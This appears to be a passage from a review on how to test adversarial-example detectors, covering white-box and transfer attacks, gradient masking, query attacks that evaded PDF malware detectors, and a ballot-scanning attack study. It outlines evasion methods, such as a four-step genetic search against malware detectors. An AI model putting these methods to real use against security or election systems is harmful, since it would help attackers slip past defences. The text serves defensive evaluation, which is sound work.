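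Pang and colleagues say that the examples made against their defence had visible noise and so were not strictly adversarial. But on CIFAR-10 the average change is smaller than the change of about 5 that Carlini and Wagner could not see when they attacked the dropout detector. Visibility also depends on where the changes fall, but the black-box result did not mean that Pang and colleagues' detector was hard to evade with small changes.

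### Whether a real attacker would know the detector

Miller and colleagues think the most reasonable test is against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Good classifier designs are often common knowledge, and an attacker can train a similar model or copy the target by querying it. Detectors are more varied, so there is no standard design to guess, and an attacker may have no way to query one. An attacker would probably need an insider's help to learn the detector's parameters, and organisations have other defences against insiders.

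They also argue that testing only whether an attack fools the classifier is misleading when a detector is present. A larger perturbation fools the classifier more often but is easier to detect, so the rate at which an attack fools both can peak at a moderate perturbation size and then decline. With an anomaly detector on CIFAR-10, this rate peaked at about 13 percent for an attacker who didn't know the detector and 25 percent for one who did.

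This reasonably describes some attackers, but several of its premises are weak. Carlini and Wagner showed that attacks on a copied detector can transfer well to the original, at least on MNIST, where their copies let them evade several detectors almost every time. Two years later, Miller and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown this. The patch detector is evidence against such transfer, so each design needs its own test of whether a copy is enough.

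A detector may also be easier to query than they suggest. They advise against returning "don't know" when the detector flags an input, because that would reveal its decision. But they also recommend responding to attacks by blocking the sender or demanding further authentication, and an attacker could infer the detector's decision from either response.

The peak rates are also not low for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts succeeded independently, five attempts would give an attacker about a 50 percent chance of at least one success at a rate of 13 percent per attempt, and a 76 percent chance at a rate of 25 percent. Miller and colleagues reply that the detector increases the attacker's work. But making an example that fooled only the classifier took an average of 0.72 seconds on their computer, so even a hundredfold increase would bring the time to just over a minute.

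The 25 percent is the success rate of one adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed around the particular defence, and somebody else might design a better one. MagNet, for example, looked strong until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for it. The result of a test without an adaptive attacker therefore depends partly on how well the owner keeps the detector's details secret. The owner can't easily check that secrecy, which is a good reason to run a white-box test even if most real attackers would know less.

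### When a white-box attack fails and a black-box one works

A detector that survives the white-box attack used in a test can still fail against a black-box one, because a particular white-box attack can do worse than an attack transferred from a source model. Only the best possible white-box attack is sure to do at least as well as any black-box attack, since an attacker who has the target's parameters can always ignore them and use a source model instead.

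One cause is gradient masking, in which the target's gradient is a poor guide to the changes that would fool it. Suppose the target's loss rises by 0.1 over a short distance in one direction and then levels off, while in another direction it is flat at first and then rises by 3. A single-step white-box attack moves the full allowed distance in the first direction and fails. A source model without the small initial rise may have a gradient that points in the second direction, in which case the transferred attack succeeds.

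Transferred examples did better than white-box ones against the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples. This happened because, as Tramèr and colleagues found, the model's loss curved sharply close to the images, so the gradients there were a poor guide to the direction in which the loss rose further away. These gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary Inception v3, whereas under defensive distillation the gradients had vanished.

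A small change to the white-box attack fixed most of the problem. The attacker first takes a random step with half the budget, which moves the image away from the sharp curvature, and then computes one gradient and spends the other half:

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Single step along its own gradient | 26.6% |
| Single step transferred from Inception v4 | 36.3% |
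| Two steps, each along its own gradient | 58.3% |
| Random step, then a step along its own gradient | 64.8% |

The network's error rate on unaltered images was 22.0 percent, so the original white-box attack raised it by less than 5 percentage points. That result alone would have made the network look almost immune. With the random step, the white-box attack did much better than the transferred one, as expected.

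The same problem can affect detectors. The patch detector's noise removal has no usable gradient, so Arvinte and colleagues had to approximate one in their white-box attack. The attack succeeded at an average of 22.8 percent of patch positions when they limited the size of the change and 32.1 percent when they did not. A better approximation might raise these figures, so they are lower limits on what a white-box attacker can achieve.

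A black-box attack that beats the white-box attack is a sign that the white-box test is too weak. If both attacks fail, gradient masking is still possible, since the black-box attack may have failed only because its source models were poor.

### Attackers who query the target

A transfer test leaves out attackers who learn from the target's outputs. A transferred attack can fail just because the source model's gradient is poorly aligned with the target's. An attacker who can see the target's scores can instead estimate its gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring the effect on the scores. The estimate's alignment with the true gradient is close to 1, so a low transfer rate gives no protection against this attacker.

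Some query attacks don't need gradients at all. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files with a method called genetic programming, which works by trial and selection:

1. Make 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting parts, with the new parts taken from harmless files.
2. Open each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still behaves maliciously.
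3. Send the variants to the detector and keep those with the most harmless scores.
4. Change these at random and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

The attack targeted Hidost, a detector based on how the parts of a file fit together, and a reimplementation of PDFrate. For each detector, it produced a working evasive variant of all 500 malicious files. On one desktop computer, it took an average of about 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. Šrndić and Laskov's own most aggressive attack had almost never evaded Hidost.

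Xu and colleagues then tested the evasive files from each attack on the other detector. Files made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but files made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2. A transfer test from PDFrate would therefore have made Hidost look almost impossible to evade, even though an attacker who could query Hidost succeeded every time.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the detectors' features. Adding pages to a file changes many of the counts PDFrate uses, such as the number of fonts, but few of the structural features Hidost uses. The changes needed to evade Hidost often alter PDFrate's counts as a side effect.

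*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between query and transfer attacks. The study tested eight models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In its scenario, an attacker with access to the ballot printer adds faint marks so that an empty bubble counts as filled. American elections don't yet fully rely on such models, and the study is meant to find the risks before they do.

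One of the models, a transformer called CaiT, correctly classified all 500 test images before the attacks. Three query attacks reduced its accuracy to 49 or 50 percent, and two of them used only the model's labels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. Five of the six transfer attacks left its accuracy at 100 percent. For the sixth, the paper gives 94.6 percent in one table and 100 percent in another. The transfer attackers had also queried the target and used its labels to train their source model, so they knew more than an attacker with only similar data.

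The order partly reversed when Acharya and colleagues printed and rescanned the altered images. Four of the eight models then correctly classified every image from all five query attacks. But one transfer attack, whose source model was trained on scanned images, reduced those four models' accuracy to between 52 and 69 percent. Resistance to query attacks therefore doesn't prove resistance to transfer attacks either.

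Many accuracies in the digital test were exactly 50 percent. Because half the images showed filled bubbles and half showed empty ones, this suggests that some attacks fooled a model on every image of one kind and none of the other. Such an attack could work every time or never for someone who wants empty bubbles to count as filled, and readers can't tell which from the average accuracy.

A defender can make querying harder. Xu and colleagues think that hiding the scores, or adding noise to them, might make their search infeasible, though the ballot study shows that labels alone can be enough for other attacks. Miller and colleagues used their anomaly detector to look for the synthetic images that an attacker sends to the target to get labels for training a source model. Its AUC exceeded 0.97 in the later rounds of querying when it examined enough queries together. But such defences don't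 work against someone who can run a copy of the detector offline, as customers of a security product might.

### What a sound report contains

A report on a detector should first state separately what the attacker knows about the classifier and about the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same three levels of knowledge about the detector as Carlini and Wagner, and adds three for the classifier. An attacker may know everything about the classifier, only its training data, or nothing beyond its answers to queries. Pairing the two sets of levels gives nine combinations, and "black-box" could refer to several of them. These categories don't fit every case, since the attacker in the patch experiment had the detector's training data but not its architecture. The report should therefore also list the data the attacker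 had, the permitted queries and the number of attempts.

The tests need several source models. Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three and preferably five or more. They suggest mixing similar and dissimilar models, using thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35 on their 0-to-1 similarity scale. These values come from the typical range for convolutional networks and may not suit other designs. When testing a detector, the sources should also include copies of the detector, because an attacker with only a copy of the classifier can't practise evading detection.

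The report should give the strongest result as well as the average for each combination of source and attack. The winning defence in the 2017 competition scored an average of 95.3 percent across the submitted attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy against some of them was as low as 11.8 percent. Another team's defence kept at least 53.6 percent accuracy against every attack.

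Even for one attack, the average and strongest results can be far apart. The white-box attack on the patch detector had success rates of 22.8 and 32.1 percent when averaged over patch positions, but 72.7 and 87.8 percent when the attacker could choose the best of 40 positions for each image. In another test, the attacker didn't know the detector but tried many positions, and the detector caught the patch at every position for only 8 percent of images. That test counted any missed patch as a failure, which may include patches that had not fooled the classifier.

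Evaluators should run a white-box test alongside the black-box ones, using an attack designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. They should report how the attack handles any part of the defence that has no usable gradient, and whether more steps or random starting points make it stronger. If a transferred attack does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs more work before its result is useful evidence about the detector.

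Finally, the report should give the detector's true-positive rate on attacks that fool the classifier, at a stated false-positive rate. It should also give the joint evasion rate over all attempts. An AUC is not a substitute for these rates. Against the weakest patches Arvinte and colleagues tested, their detector had an AUC of 0.93, but it flagged 26 percent of harmless images when set to catch 95 percent of those attacks.
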